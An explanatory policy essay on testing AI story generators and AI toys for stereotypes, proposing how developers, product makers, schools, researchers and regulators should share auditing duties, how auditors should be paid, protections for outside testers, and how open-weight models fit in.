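Common Sense Media and PIRG have done much of the public testing of AI products for children. Common Sense Media describes its method as a comprehensive test against eight principles, and it has looked for stereotypes in teaching tools. Its January 2026 assessment of AI toys mainly found other dangers. Carley mentions content about drugs, sex and risky activities. The assessment recommended "extreme caution" with these toys for children between 6 and 13, according to *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026).

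| Test | Stereotypes among the reported topics? | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' self-audits, reviewed in 2025 | Yes | Refusals, toxic language and fixed questions |
| Common Sense Media, teaching tools, 2025 | Yes | Lesson content and behaviour plans |
| Common Sense Media, Gemini for schools, 2026 | Yes | Lesson plans, grading and images |
| Common Sense Media, AI toys, 2026 | No | Drugs, sex and risky activities |
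| PIRG, four toys, 2025 | No | Sexual content, dangerous advice and privacy |
| PIRG, seven toys, 2026 | No | Sexual content, dangerous objects and privacy |

Talking toys, whose stories parents can't read in advance, seem to have had the least testing for stereotypes. The toy tests may have found a few stereotypes that weren't widely reported. Universities have done most of the large counts of characters in AI-generated stories, but they have usually tested the underlying models, not the toys or apps.

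Outside researchers can generate thousands of stories cheaply, and they have no product to protect. But they can't correct the bias they find, so they must rely on publicity or a regulator. Universities also reward new findings more than repeated checks of the same app. Shieh and colleagues collected their stories in 2023 and presented them at a conference in 2025, by which time developers had replaced the models. A regulator is better suited to routine checks because it can require a company to respond, but it needs staff and a budget.

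### A way to divide the work

No party can see everything, correct everything and also be trusted to report on itself. It therefore makes sense to split the duty:

1. Developers ask customers whether a product is for children, publish results for open-ended stories in each major language, and announce changes to the model. They also give auditors access to versions they haven't released.
2. Product makers test the finished app or toy, publish the results and correct what they find.
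3. Schools refuse to buy a story generator without recent results for the version they will use.
4. Researchers and regulators repeat a sample of the tests and publish any disagreement.

Each party may try to pass responsibility for detecting bias to another. Cross complains in Daily Voice that some AI companies say their chatbots aren't for children but let toy makers use them, and leave safety to "unvetted third parties". One party should therefore be responsible for the stories a child hears, and the product maker is the natural choice. The developer would be responsible for false or missing information about its model.

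A developer that also sells the product, as Google does with Storybook, has both duties. So does the company behind a general chatbot that parents use for bedtime stories. Much of the work would then fall on a few large companies that can easily afford it. Their share may grow in California and New York, where temporary bans on many AI toys take effect in early 2027.

Small companies need a cheaper way to comply. Most of an audit's cost is for planning, analysis and reporting, so a regulator or university could help by publishing a free test kit with prompts, software and a report template. A small app maker could then run the standard test itself and pay only for a human check of a sample. The kit would also make results comparable, as long as outside testers kept some prompts secret.

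### Who pays the auditor

Independent audits cost money, and whoever pays can influence the result. If an app maker chooses its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient, because a strict one may not be hired again.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. The auditors became 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

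The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the central fund. Counts of heroines are also easier to check than measurements of smoke. Still, the same arrangement would suit story generators. Product makers would pay into a fund according to their number of users, a regulator would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a few audits. Auditors shouldn't sell corrections to the companies they audit, since they would profit from finding problems.

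Nonprofits also have outside ties. Donors fund PIRG's work, and Common Sense Media joined OpenAI in backing the California ballot measure. These ties are a good reason not to rely on a single outside tester, though they don't show that Common Sense Media's ratings are lenient.

### Protecting outside testers

Researchers who test a product without its maker's permission may lose their accounts or be sued for breach of contract, even if they commit no crime. In 2020 a federal court in Washington found that researchers would not commit a crime under the main US hacking law merely by breaking websites' terms of service to test for discrimination. But in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform.

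*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asks AI developers to promise not to sue or suspend good-faith researchers. In return, developers of story generators could require researchers to use invented children in their prompts, keep to a reasonable number of requests, and show the company their results before publishing them.

The protection should also let researchers use ordinary accounts without identifying themselves in advance. Otherwise a company could recognise the testers and give them better stories than it gives families. Companies may reasonably worry that people will claim to be researchers to get around safety rules, but a request for 1,000 bedtime stories poses little risk.

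### Models that anyone can download

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computers. A toy maker can use it without opening an account, so a question on a sign-up form wouldn't help. The developer usually can't tell which products use the model, and it can't cut off a toy maker the way OpenAI cut off FoloToy. If the developer later publishes a less biased version, toys already sold may keep using the old one.

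A law that made developers of open models responsible for every later use would probably discourage them from publishing their models. That would also make auditing harder, because open models are easier to study. OLMo 3's developer published copies of the model from every stage of training, which let researchers see how post-training changed the characters. Outsiders could not have done this with a model available only through an account.

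Developers of open-weight models can still test stories before release and publish the results with the model, including the settings they used. The rest of the duty must fall on the product maker, which chooses the version and runs it. The maker has a heavier burden than if it rented a model, but it also has more control. It can keep the same version for years, so an audit stays valid for longer, and it can retrain the model to correct a bias. A company that retrains an open model and supplies it to other toy makers becomes a developer and should publish new test results, because the original ones no longer apply to its model.
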